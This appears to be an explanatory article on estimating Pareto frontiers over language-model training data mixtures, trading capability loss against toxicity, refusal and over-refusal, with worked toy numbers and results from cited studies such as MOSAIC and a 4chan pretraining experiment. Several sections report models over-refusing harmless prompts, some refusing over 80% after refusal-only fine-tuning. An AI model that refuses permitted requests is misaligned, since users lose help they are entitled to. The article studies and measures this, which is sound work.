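# Estimating Pareto frontiers over training data mixtures

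## Data mixtures, competing objectives and the Pareto frontier

Developers train a large language model on a mixture of different kinds of text, such as web pages, code, scientific articles, books and forum posts. The proportions affect what the model does well and badly. More of one kind of text can improve one outcome, such as how well the model predicts ordinary prose, and worsen another, such as how often it produces abusive language. The Pareto frontier over training data mixtures, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is the set of achievable results for which no change of mixture would improve one outcome without worsening another. Estimating the frontier means working out where those results lie without training a full-size model on every mixture.

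### Domains, mixtures and the simplex

A domain is a source or topic group of training text whose share the developer can set separately. A document's domain depends on how someone chose to divide the text. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats domains as cells in a partition, which can be coarse or fine. *LinMix* (Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk, 2026) divides one web corpus into 24 topics for some experiments and into 288 combinations of topic and format for others.

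A mixture is a list of each domain's share of the training data. These shares, also called mixture weights, are each zero or more and sum to one. If the training budget is 100 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), a mixture weight of 0.1 means 10 billion tokens come from that domain.

The simplex is the set of all possible mixtures of the given domains. For two domains it is a line segment, for three a triangle, and for K domains a shape with K − 1 dimensions, because the other shares determine the last one. Mao and Du (2026), in *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment*, point out that statisticians know this geometry from recipe problems, where the taste of a food depends on the proportions of its ingredients. In both settings, raising one share lowers at least one other, so "the effect of forum text" means little unless we specify which text it replaces. Mao and Du reanalysed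 a public set of small training runs and found that several domains, especially web text, looked weak on their own but helped in combination with others.

Some mixtures in the simplex may also be impractical. If a small domain gets a large share, the developer has to repeat that domain's documents, which brings diminishing returns after a few passes. Baniecki and colleagues therefore cap every domain's share.

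### Dominance, with a toy example

An objective is an outcome that the developer wants to minimize or maximize. One mixture dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes of all mixtures that no other mixture dominates. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020) distinguishes the Pareto-optimal set (here, the mixtures) from the Pareto front (their outcomes). We can still say loosely that a mixture "lies on the frontier" when its outcome does.

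Here is an invented example; no experiment produced its numbers. Suppose a corpus has two domains, filtered web text and unfiltered forum text. Let x be the share of forum text, which the supply limits to 0.3. A model trained at share x ends up with

- capability loss L(x) = 2.50 + 0.20 exp(−8x)
- toxicity T(x) = 0.05 + 0.05 exp(6x)

Capability loss measures how poorly the model predicts text held back from training. Toxicity is the fraction of the model's sampled outputs that a classifier flags as toxic. Lower is better for both.

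| Forum share x | Capability loss L(x) | Toxicity T(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.700 | 0.100 |
| 0.05 | 2.634 | 0.117 |
| 0.10 | 2.590 | 0.141 |
| 0.15 | 2.560 | 0.173 |
| 0.20 | 2.540 | 0.216 |
| 0.25 | 2.527 | 0.274 |
| 0.30 | 2.518 | 0.352 |

Every x in the range is on the frontier. The slope of L is −1.6 exp(−8x), which is always negative, and the slope of T is 0.3 exp(6x), which is always positive. The larger of any two shares has lower loss but higher toxicity, so neither dominates the other.

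That is specific to having a single adjustable proportion and two objectives that trade off against each other. With a third domain, such as badly garbled web pages, some mixtures become worse than others on both objectives. If one of them had a loss of 2.60 and a toxicity of 0.15, the mixture at x = 0.10 would dominate it, with a loss of 2.590 and a toxicity of 0.141. With many domains, dominated mixtures can fill most of the simplex, and the task is to find the others.

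*Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) examines a real tradeoff similar to the one in the toy example. It tests training methods meant to let a model read toxic text without learning to write it. In the ordinary baseline, more toxic training text consistently improved the model's understanding of toxicity, and the control model, which had no added Reddit text in its training data, was the worst of the models at predicting Reddit text. The researchers compared understanding with toxic generation and looked for the Pareto frontier between the two. Their proposed method changes how the model trains on toxic text and doesn't settle what share of the training data that text should be. But the tension is the same as in the table, because the text that teaches a model about abuse is itself abusive.

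### Mixture weights are not preference weights

The word "weight" has two meanings in this subject. Mixture weights are shares of training data. Preference weights express how much each objective matters when combining several objectives into one score, which is called scalarization. The most common kind of scalarization is the weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by its preference weight and adds the results.

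In the toy example, equal preference weights of 0.5 and 0.5 lead to mixture weights of about 0.12 for forum text and 0.88 for filtered text, because that mixture minimizes 0.5 L(x) + 0.5 T(x). Preference weights of 0.8 on capability and 0.2 on toxicity lead to a forum share of about 0.22, and reversing those preference weights lowers the share to about 0.02. The number of mixture weights can also differ from the number of preference weights. A developer with 17 domains and two objectives has 17 mixture weights and two preference weights.

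Preference weights also depend on units in a way that is easy to overlook. Suppose the developer records toxicity in percent, so that 0.141 becomes 14.1, and keeps the equal weights. The toxicity term now grows a hundred times faster, and the best forum share drops from 0.12 to zero. Nobody's values changed. An "equal" weighting is a claim about the exchange rate between two measurements, and it needs a defence like any other. (A weighted sum can also miss parts of the frontier altogether when the frontier is not convex, as *Random Hypervolume Scalarizations for Provable Multi-Objective Black Box Optimization* (2020) notes; the toy frontier is convex, so the trouble does not arise there.)

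The hypervolume scores a whole set of outcomes by the size of the region that the set dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. With two objectives, this size is an area. For the toy mixtures at x = 0.10 and x = 0.20, we can put the reference point at a loss of 2.75 and a toxicity of 0.40, which is worse than anything in the table.

- The first outcome dominates a rectangle of (2.75 − 2.590) × (0.40 − 0.141) = 0.0414.
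- The second dominates (2.75 − 2.540) × (0.40 − 0.216) = 0.0386.
- The rectangles overlap in (2.75 − 2.590) × (0.40 − 0.216) = 0.0294.

The hypervolume is 0.0414 + 0.0386 − 0.0294 = 0.0506. Adding the mixture at x = 0.15 would raise it by about 0.0013, the area of the small corner that neither rectangle covered. Adding the garbled-text mixture would not change it, because a dominated outcome adds no area. According to Guerreiro and colleagues, the hypervolume is higher when outcomes are close to the true frontier and well spread along it. Its value also depends on the reference point, so two hypervolumes are comparable only if they use the same reference point.

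### What a point on the frontier costs

A formula gives L(0.10) directly, but in practice someone has to train a model at that mixture and then test it. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) writes the task as two nested optimizations. The inner one trains the model to find its parameters for a given mixture, and the outer one searches over mixtures. Each step of the outer search requires a complete training run, which makes the direct approach impractical for large models.

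Baniecki and colleagues report that training a one-billion-parameter model on 32 billion tokens took 233 GPU-hours, and training a four-billion-parameter model on 80 billion tokens took about 1,700. Training one model for each of the seven rows of the toy table would therefore take about 1,600 GPU-hours at the smaller size and 12,000 at the larger. Both sizes are still small. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, gives about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 GPUs for a 32-billion-parameter model, from the start of training to evaluation. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs $2.75 million. About 47 of those days went to pretraining, the long first stage in which the mixture matters here, and this stage would have to be repeated for each additional point on the frontier.

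The number of candidate mixtures also grows quickly with the number of domains. If shares move in steps of one tenth, three domains allow 66 mixtures and seventeen allow more than five million.

### The usual three steps

Most work on the problem therefore estimates a mixture's outcome, which takes much less compute than measuring it directly. *Olmix* (Chen, Murray and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to configure such methods, describes a procedure that many of them share.

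1. Train a set of proxy runs, which are cheap training runs of small models, each on a different mixture, and measure the objectives on every one.
2. Fit a surrogate to the results. A surrogate is a function that predicts an objective from the mixture without training a model.
3. Optimize the surrogate over the simplex, or over the part of it that the data supply allows, and train the full-size model on the mixture that comes out.

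Later work often compares its results with those of RegMix, a 2025 method. According to Mao and Du, its developers trained 512 proxy models of one million parameters, each on a billion tokens, using mixtures of 17 domains from the Pile, a public text collection. They fitted a regression from domain shares to the measured target, used it to score a large pool of simulated mixtures, and chose the one with the best predicted result for larger-scale training.

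Baniecki and colleagues needed 0.2 GPU-hours to train a 30-million-parameter proxy. At that rate, 512 proxies take roughly 100 GPU-hours, less than half of what a single billion-parameter model takes. Methods differ in how many proxies they need, and *FastMix* (2026) describes a method that needs only one.

Someone who did not know the toy formulas could follow the same steps by training small models at, say, x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, measuring loss and toxicity on each, and fitting one curve to the four losses and another to the four toxicity rates. The curves would then give predictions for every share in between. A popular surrogate, known as a data mixing law, predicts an objective as a constant plus a multiple of an exponential, with a weighted sum of the domain shares in the exponent. Both toy curves have exactly this shape, so the method may fit real outcomes less well.

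The accuracy of the fitted optimum depends on two extrapolations, which Xu and colleagues describe as a double transfer. The optimum must carry over from the mixtures in the proxy runs to untried mixtures, and from small models to the large one. For the second transfer, RegMix relies on the ranking of mixtures staying the same across model sizes, even though the losses themselves will change.

If the ranking of mixtures by loss and the ranking by toxicity both stay the same as the model is scaled up, then the same mixtures are on the frontier for the large model, because dominance depends only on comparisons within each objective. However, the rankings do not determine how much toxicity increases for a given improvement in loss. That trade-off could be completely different for the large model, and so could the mixture that a particular weighted sum selects.

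### One score, one mixture

Most published methods optimize a single score, often an average, and so return one mixture rather than a frontier. *Olmix* minimizes the average error over a suite of tasks. *FastMix* minimizes the loss on one subset of the Pile, drawn from web pages. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) uses a model's average rank across benchmarks of language understanding, mathematics and code as its score, and averages the most promising candidates into one final mixture. Some methods try to improve the worst result instead of the mean, which changes the mixture they select, but they still return only one.

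In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) come closer to mapping the trade-off. During post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant, they train several copies of a model on different mixtures. They then combine the copies' parameters in varying proportions, using an optimizer to search for proportions likely to increase the hypervolume of the scores. This is a frontier search in the full sense, but they keep only the combination with the highest mean score.

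A developer who already knows how much of one objective to trade for another needs only one mixture. The frontier is useful because developers often don't know this, or because several people have to agree on it. Suppose the developer in the toy example will accept a toxicity of at most 0.15. The best forum share is then about 0.116, with a loss of 2.579. Raising the ceiling to 0.20 lowers the loss by 0.033, and raising it again to 0.25 lowers it by only another 0.015, less than half as much. This comparison would help people decide where to set the ceiling, but they can't get it from the single mixture at x = 0.12.

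Getting this information need not take more proxy runs, since the same small models can be evaluated on a second test. The method that Chen and colleagues recommend in *Olmix* fits a separate surrogate for each task before averaging the predictions, so the surrogates needed to estimate a frontier are available after its second step. But its 52 tasks cover mathematics, code and commonsense question answering, so estimating a frontier between capability and safety would also need a measure of safety.

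## Choosing the capability and safety measures

The mixtures on the frontier between capability and safety can change with how the developer measures each one. A developer might measure capability by loss on held-out text or accuracy on exam questions, and safety by how rarely the model writes toxic text or helps with a harmful request. Some effects of this choice follow from the definition of dominance, so we can work them out without training a model. In the proofs below, lower is better for every objective.

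### Rescaling and thresholds

Suppose we replace toxicity T with g(T), where g is strictly increasing. Then g(a) < g(b) exactly when a < b, and g(a) = g(b) exactly when a = b. Every comparison between two mixtures comes out as before, so the same mixtures stay on the frontier. It makes no difference whether the developer records toxicity as a fraction or a percentage, or replaces loss with perplexity, which is the exponential of loss. (A weighted sum can still select a different mixture, as it did when toxicity changed to percent.)

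The same argument applies to measures with no formula connecting them. If two toxicity classifiers rank all the mixtures in the same order, ties included, they give the same frontier, even if one flags three times as many outputs as the other.

A pass/fail limit is different because it makes many unequal values equal. Suppose the developer in the toy example records only whether T is at most 0.12. T reaches 0.12 where exp(6x) = 1.4, at a forum share of about x = 0.056. Every smaller share also passes, but x = 0.056 dominates them because it has the lowest loss, 2.628. Every larger share fails, and x = 0.3 has the lowest loss among those, 2.518. The frontier therefore shrinks from every share between 0 and 0.3 to these two points. More generally, with k safety levels and one other objective, the frontier has at most k outcomes, because only the lowest loss at each level can be on it.

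The mixture at x = 0.08 narrowly fails, with a toxicity of 0.131, while the mixture at x = 0.3 has a toxicity of 0.352. The pass/fail measure gives both mixtures the same score, so x = 0.3 dominates x = 0.08, a ranking few developers would agree with.

The same collapse happens with real data. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, fine-tuned five Arabic-capable models on mixtures of helpful answers to benign requests and refusals of harmful ones. They then measured how often each model refused benign and harmful prompts. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B:

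| Training mixture (benign/refusal) | Benign prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.3% | 69.9% |
| 95/5 | 18.8% | 92.0% |
| 80/20 | 27.8% | 95.8% |
| 70/30 | 30.6% | 96.0% |

No row dominates another. But if we record only whether the model refuses at least 90% of harmful prompts, the limit Zbib and colleagues use as an illustration, the 95/5 mixture dominates the two below it. Only the starting model and the 95/5 mixture remain on the frontier. This pass/fail measure also doesn't show how many more benign prompts a model would refuse under a stricter limit. For the four models that could reach 95%, raising the limit from 90% to 95% increased refusals of benign prompts by 7.8 to 23.4 percentage points. The fifth model, Fanar, averaged 89.95% across three training runs that differed only in their random seed, and passed the 90% limit in two of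 them.

Measures that look continuous can also depend on a threshold. An unsafe rate is the share of responses whose severity exceeds a threshold, and moving that threshold can change how the mixtures rank. For example, every response from mixture A might have a severity of 0.6, while half of mixture B's responses have a severity of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. A's unsafe rate is then 100% at a threshold of 0.5 and zero at 0.8, while B's is 50% at both.

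In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) scored the same responses with the scorers from five safety benchmarks. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the unsafe rate was 97% with that benchmark's own scorer, which counts almost any answer as unsafe, and about 12% with a scorer that requires specific harmful detail. That gap alone would not change which mixtures are on the frontier, but the models' ranking changed too. Among 13 open models, the safest and least safe mostly kept their ranks while those in the middle changed rank, and one model fine-tuned for finance spanned nine rank positions across combinations of prompts and scorers. The three least stable models were all fine-tuned for a particular field. Candidates in a mixture search are also often variants of one model, so their ranking may be just as unstable.

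### Adding and averaging objectives

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Suppose mixture x is on the frontier for loss and toxicity, and we add over-refusal as a third objective. If some mixture y dominates x on all three, then y is at least as good as x on loss and toxicity. It can't be strictly better on either, because then it would have dominated x before, so it must tie with x on both. Every mixture on the old frontier therefore stays on the new one, unless another mixture ties with it on loss and toxicity and does better on over-refusal. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, states the same rule. Pass/fail measures and small test sets produce a lot of ties.

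Adding over-refusal as a third objective may bring other mixtures onto the frontier. A mixture joins if its over-refusal is lower than that of every mixture that used to dominate it. However, *Multiobjective Test Problems with Degenerate Pareto Fronts* (2018) includes a theorem that a third objective leaves the Pareto set unchanged if it is a non-decreasing function of the first two. If y dominates x on the first two objectives, y can't be worse on the third, so it still dominates x.

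If every safety test is its own objective, nearly every mixture may be on the frontier, and then the frontier doesn't help anyone choose. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) reports this effect on a family of artificial optimization problems. Fewer than 5% of solutions were Pareto optimal with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99% with twenty. The percentages will be different for data mixtures.

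Averaging safety measures reduces the number of objectives, but it can remove mixtures from the Pareto frontier. Let A be the average of two safety measures, S₁ and S₂, where lower is better. If mixture y dominates mixture x on loss, S₁ and S₂, then y's loss and A are both no higher than x's, and at least one of them is strictly lower. Therefore y also dominates x on loss and A. Every mixture that was dominated before averaging is still dominated afterwards, so averaging never adds mixtures to the frontier.

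Averaging the two safety measures removes points that do well on one and badly on the other. For example, three hypothetical mixtures with equal loss might have harmful compliance and over-refusal rates of 2% and 30%, 10% and 10%, and 25% and 3%. None dominates another, but their averages are 16%, 10% and 14%, so only the second stays on the frontier. A developer of a content-moderation system might have preferred the first, and a developer of an assistant for sensitive medical questions might have preferred something closer to the third.

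Averages of this kind are common. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) summarizes the trade-off by averaging the refusal rate on harmless prompts with the success rate of attacks. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, averages five benchmarks into one score. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter et al., 2026) examined the four that concern harmful requests. Three of them had average pass rates of 92% to 94%, so those benchmarks hardly distinguished between language models. The fourth, HarmBench, measures more than one ability. A statistical model that gave each language model separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text predicted held-out results better than any that used a single refusal ability.

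### Safety measures that follow capability

Suppose that the developer replaces T with a safety measure that is an increasing function of loss, so that models which predict text better also get better safety scores. The mixture with the lowest loss then dominates all the others. In the toy example, the developer would see no trade-off and would choose x = 0.3, the most toxic mixture in the range. If the developer instead kept T and added this measure as a third objective, the theorem above guarantees that the frontier would stay the same.

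*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to check whether a safety benchmark mostly measures capability. It combines each model's results on a set of capability benchmarks into one score, using the direction along which the models differ most (the first principal component). It then computes the rank correlation between this score and the safety benchmark, treating correlations below 40% as low. Across 26 chat models, the correlation was 79% for MT-Bench and 62% for Chatbot Arena, two measures of how well models satisfy human preferences. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so by that comparison the two were hard to distinguish from capability tests.

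Those models are old now, but the problem persists. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability tests than with each other. Accuracy on BBQ, a popular bias test, correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. This makes sense because many of its questions describe two people and ask something that the description doesn't settle. A model may choose one of the people because it is prejudiced or because it reasons poorly.

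These correlations come from models of different sizes and from different developers. A mixture study usually fixes the size and training budget, so the correlation could be quite different and is worth recomputing on the proxy runs. A strong negative correlation is acceptable because it reflects the trade-off that the developer wants to map.

Overlap can also arise when the capability measure rewards safety. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) used a benchmark that rates software agents separately on safety and helpfulness. Under the benchmark's original instructions, helpfulness essentially meant completing the task safely. Plaut deleted the references to safety, and the two scores were then almost uncorrelated across the training data (R² = 0.01). Among the models trained on this data, however, safer models were consistently less helpful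 (R² = 0.77). Training on the average of the two scores produced another point on the same trade-off line. The original instructions might have hidden part of this trade-off, since unsafe behaviour would have lowered both scores.

### MOSAIC: one set of models, several frontiers

In *MOSAIC*, Dou and Yang (2026) searched for a fine-tuning mixture that balances three objectives: resisting harmful requests over several turns of conversation, avoiding over-refusal, and following instructions. They had one pool of training data for each objective. In each of five rounds, an automated agent looked at where the previous model had failed and proposed a new mixture. Every round started again from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used a million tokens. The search took about 2.2 hours on four GPUs.

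The scores during the search ran from 1 to 5, with higher being better. The first mixture, which was half safety data, raised the safety score from 2.76 to 3.23 but lowered the over-refusal score from 4.67 to 3.64. The last mixture had 35% safety data, 45% over-refusal data and 20% instruction data, and scored 4.67 on safety and 4.41 on over-refusal. It beat the third round's mixture on both objectives, but the third round's mixture is still on Dou and Yang's frontier because the frontier also includes instruction following, where it scored 3.70 and the last mixture scored 3.65.

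That gap of 0.05 is weak evidence. The third, fourth and fifth rounds all used the same shares of the three pools, yet their safety scores were 4.46, 3.97 and 4.67. Dou and Yang attribute the differences to changes in the mix within each pool, but they trained only one model per round, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

They then used outside tests to compare the last round's model, which we call the searched mixture, with the unmodified base model and a model fine-tuned on a random million-token mixture. The base model represents the option of not fine-tuning. All figures in the table are percentages.

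| Test | Base model | Random mixture | Searched mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attack success (lower is better)** | | | |
| X-Teaming | 76.0 | 1.0 | 15.0 |
| ActorAttack | 51.0 | 21.5 | 26.0 |
| Crescendo | 91.0 | 17.0 | 63.0 |
| **Over-refusal (lower is better)** | | | |
| XSTest | 7.20 | 18.00 | 5.20 |
| OKTest | 4.00 | 26.67 | 5.33 |
| OR-Bench | 4.67 | 17.67 | 4.33 |
| PHTest | 11.00 | 36.33 | 9.33 |
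| **Capability (higher is better)** | | | |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68.48 | 69.20 | 69.26 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 81.73 | 78.54 | 81.20 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 74.68 | 47.32 | 78.19 |

The three attacks rank the models in the same order, so for this comparison it doesn't matter which one we use. The other choices do matter:

| Objectives | Base model | Random mixture | Searched mixture |
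|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, MMLU | dominated | on frontier | on frontier, by 0.06 points |
| Attack success, GSM8K | on frontier | on frontier | on frontier |
| Attack success, MMLU, XSTest | dominated | on frontier | on frontier |
| Attack success, MMLU, OKTest | on frontier | on frontier | on frontier |

On attack success and MMLU, the random mixture dominates the base model and nearly dominates the searched mixture, which scores only 0.06 percentage points higher on MMLU. Another random seed could easily reverse that difference. The random mixture would be a reasonable choice on these two measures alone, even though the model trained on it refuses between 18% and 36% of harmless prompts, depending on the test. If we add any of the over-refusal tests as a measure, the searched mixture is clearly on the frontier.

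Whether the base model is on the frontier depends on which over-refusal test we add. With XSTest, OR-Bench or PHTest, the searched mixture dominates it. With OKTest, the base model is on the frontier because it has the lowest refusal rate of the three models. The result depends on very few prompts. The base model refused 18 of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, *XSTest*, 2023), and the searched one refused 13. On the 300 test prompts in OKTest (Shi, Wang and colleagues, *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*, 2024), the base model refused 12 and the searched one 16.

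How researchers run and score the test may matter more than the training mixture. For the same base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *FalseReject* a refusal rate of 21% on OKTest, while Dou and Yang report 4%. Their XSTest figures are much closer, at 8.8% and 7.2%. If a stricter scorer raised the rates of all three models without changing their order, the frontier would be unaffected. But the order on OKTest depends on four prompts, so it might well change.

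Averaging safety measures can also change which models are on the frontier. The mean over the four over-refusal tests is 6.7% for the base model and 6.0% for the searched mixture, so replacing the separate tests with their mean removes the base model from the frontier. Averaging mean attack success with mean over-refusal gives 18.9% for the random mixture and 20.4% for the searched mixture. The random mixture then has the best safety score of the three, even though it refuses about a quarter of harmless prompts.

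This example concerns only fine-tuning. The base model had already learned language, facts and some refusal from earlier training, which Dou and Yang did not vary, and a million tokens is tiny next to a pretraining budget. The example is useful for seeing what the measures do, but not for finding which pretraining mixtures are on a frontier.

### Choosing a safety measure

It is usually better to collect a continuous measure than a pass/fail one, because the developer can apply a limit afterwards but can't recover toxicity rates from passes and fails. Saving the models' responses also helps. Khan and Hadfield-Menell generated each response once and reused it for all five scorers. A developer can do the same with proxy runs to see how the frontier changes under another scorer without further training.

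The choice between the mean and the worst case depends on how the harm comes about. If the concern is ordinary users occasionally seeing toxic text, the mean over typical prompts is close to what they experience. A determined attacker, though, can keep trying methods until one works, so the relevant figure for the searched mixture is Crescendo's 63% success rate rather than the 35% mean across attacks. A review of safety benchmarks, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), found that 68% use only single-turn exchanges, which would miss attacks that build up over a conversation.

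Worst-case measures are noisier. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 10% in each of ten harm categories, and the developer tests it on 100 prompts per category. The highest of the ten observed rates will typically be around 15% by chance. The worst category may also depend on the benchmark. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how different benchmarks ranked models within a category, the average correlation was 0.84 for fraud but only 0.29 for privacy and 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence.

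If refusing can improve the safety score, over-refusal should be measured too. Röttger and colleagues note that a model which refuses every prompt is harmless but useless. Zbib and colleagues produced models close to this by fine-tuning on refusals alone. Three of their five models were refusing more than 80% of benign prompts within ten training steps, and the other two within thirty. This training would look like a great success if measured only by refusal of harmful prompts. Desai and colleagues found that models which do better on refusal tests tend to do worse on over-refusal tests, so one test can't replace the other.

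Less extreme mixtures show the same tension. In *DataRx* (2026), which studies models fine-tuned on mathematics, adding safety data generally lowered attack success and raised over-refusal. With one safety dataset, however, attack success sometimes rose again as that dataset's share increased. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), over-refusal nearly doubled when refusal examples displaced general data. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tests a grid of mixtures with different amounts of safety and over-refusal data, measures both rates on each, and chooses 1,200 examples of each kind.

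Refusal is also an imperfect proxy for safety. *OR-Bench* (2024) calls refusal "a false binary", since a model can respond without either refusing or giving the harmful answer. When Zbib and colleagues had people examine 44 responses that did not effectively refuse a harmful prompt, only 25 were harmful or enabling. Nine were partial refusals that leaked something, six were confused or irrelevant, and four redirected the user to something safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that researchers are increasingly counting the helpfulness of a safe answer as well, such as whether it explains why the model can't comply.

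Over-refusal rates also depend on how partial answers are counted. On the FalseReject test, DeepSeek-R1 fully complied with 87.5% of harmless prompts, but its score rose to 99.7% when Zhang and colleagues also accepted cautious but useful partial answers. A developer should decide how to count such answers before comparing mixtures, because models trained on different mixtures may differ mainly in how often they give them.

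### Measuring safety on small models

Proxy runs make the choice harder, because many safety tests are designed for models that can hold a conversation. A pretrained model with a few million parameters mostly can't follow instructions or refuse them. If asked how to break into a house, it may just produce loosely related text. If a refusal test records zero refusals for every mixture, all the mixtures tie on safety, and the frontier depends only on capability. A test of harmful compliance can have the opposite problem and give every mixture an excellent score, because none of the models can give useful help with a burglary.

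The toxicity of sampled text is easier to measure, since the model only has to continue a passage, although toxicity before post-training may not predict toxicity after it. Another option is the loss on reference answers. The developer writes a prompt and a fixed answer of n tokens, a₁ to aₙ, and computes

loss = −(1/n) Σ log P(aₜ | prompt, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

The loss on a reference answer is the average negative log-probability the model assigns to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Measuring it requires no sampling or judge, and it changes smoothly even when the model would never produce the answer. Shi and colleagues used a closely related measure, the perplexity of five standard refusal sentences. Adding a system prompt that emphasized safety lowered this perplexity from 83.0 to 21.9 for Llama-2-7B, so the prompt made the refusals much more likely.

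Loss on the refusal can mislead, because a model that predicts text better in general will tend to have a lower loss on it. This brings back the problem of safety measures that follow capability. One remedy is to write a harmful answer as well and subtract the refusal's loss from the harmful answer's loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that mixture A gives a loss of 1.2 on the refusal and 2.0 on the harmful answer, while B gives 1.1 and 1.5. B looks safer on refusal loss alone, but A looks safer on the difference, which is 0.8 for A and 0.4 for B. The developer would also need to measure this difference on harmless prompts, where a preference for refusing is a fault.

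Even the difference depends on how the reference answers are worded. A model may be likely to refuse in other words, or to give harmful help that looks nothing like the reference. The formula also conditions each token on the earlier tokens of the reference answer, so it mostly measures how the model would continue an answer that it might never have begun. Loss on harmful text is also ambiguous by itself, since *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* treats good prediction of toxic text as a sign of understanding, which a developer may want.

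Multiple-choice questions are another substitute that calls for caution. A small model can be scored by which option it assigns the highest probability, but Desai and colleagues found that a multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like free-response refusal tests. Across the reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, a shared format predicted agreement between two tests better than a shared subject did.

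A developer can check a substitute by training models on a few of the mixtures, at a size large enough to hold a conversation, and measuring both the substitute and the behaviour. By the rescaling argument, the substitute gives the right frontier as long as it ranks the mixtures in the same order as the behaviour does, even if the values differ.

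## How the frontier moves when the safety metric changes: two pretraining experiments

The model that Dou and Yang fine-tuned in MOSAIC had already been pretrained on plenty of harmful text. The pretraining mixture determines how much of that text a model is trained on, which may affect how well post-training works. Two experiments varied this exposure. One added abusive forum posts to the pretraining data, and the other removed medical text. Both reported enough results to work out which models dominate which, and how that changes with the safety test, though neither was designed to map a whole frontier over mixtures.

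### Toxic text, before and after post-training

Developers commonly filter abusive text out of pretraining data, on the theory that a model reproduces what it is trained on. An early study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), found that filtering for toxicity made models worse at identifying toxicity and at most kinds of question answering, according to the summary in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Li and colleagues then asked whether a developer who plans to detoxify the model after pretraining should filter at all.

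One experiment trained Olmo-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, on C4, a cleaned web corpus, plus posts from the anonymous forum 4chan. The 4chan share ran from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, with two random seeds for each share. The toxicity test used 3,000 prompts sampled from each of two sets. ToxiGen contains benign and toxic statements about 13 demographic groups, and RealToxicityPrompts contains unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic completions. Perspective API, an automatic toxicity rater, scored the model's continuations from 0 to 100. The capability measure was loss on ordinary web text.

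These are the results for the clean mixture and the 10% mixture. Lower is better in every column.

| Treatment after pretraining | 4chan share | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 0% | 32.12 | 31.00 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 10% | 29.07 | 24.84 | 2.62 |
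| Weak steering | 0% | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| Weak steering | 10% | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 0% | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| Medium steering | 10% | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 0% | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| Strong steering | 10% | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

With no treatment, the clean mixture dominates the 10% mixture on either toxicity test. A single prompt reverses this, because the two prompted models have the same loss and the one trained on 4chan data is less toxic on both tests.

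Steering changes the model's internal activations while it generates text. Li and colleagues find directions in those activations that correspond to toxicity, then shift the activations of 30 attention heads (components that pass information between words) away from toxicity. At any one strength, neither mixture dominates, because the 10% model is less toxic but has a higher loss. But the developer chooses the strength, so it makes more sense to compare the steered models across all strengths. On ToxiGen, the weakly steered 10% model dominates the clean model steered at medium or strong strength. On RealToxicityPrompts, it dominates the clean model steered at medium strength by 0.32 points, but the strongly steered clean model stays on the frontier.

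The lowest toxicity scores come with much higher loss. Strong steering raises the 10% model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23, or from about 14 to 25 in perplexity. Few developers would want that model, even though it is on the frontier.

Li and colleagues also applied two ordinary kinds of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other.

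| 4chan share | SFT: ToxiGen | SFT: RealToxicityPrompts | SFT: loss | DPO: ToxiGen | DPO: RealToxicityPrompts | DPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.27 | 28.00 | 2.68 | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 5% | 38.40 | 26.21 | 2.69 | 33.91 | 19.85 | 2.70 |
| 10% | 37.62 | 25.78 | 2.71 | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |
| 15% | 37.45 | 25.81 | 2.73 | 26.88 | 13.19 | 2.74 |
| 20% | 38.20 | 26.39 | 2.75 | 29.34 | 15.97 | 2.75 |

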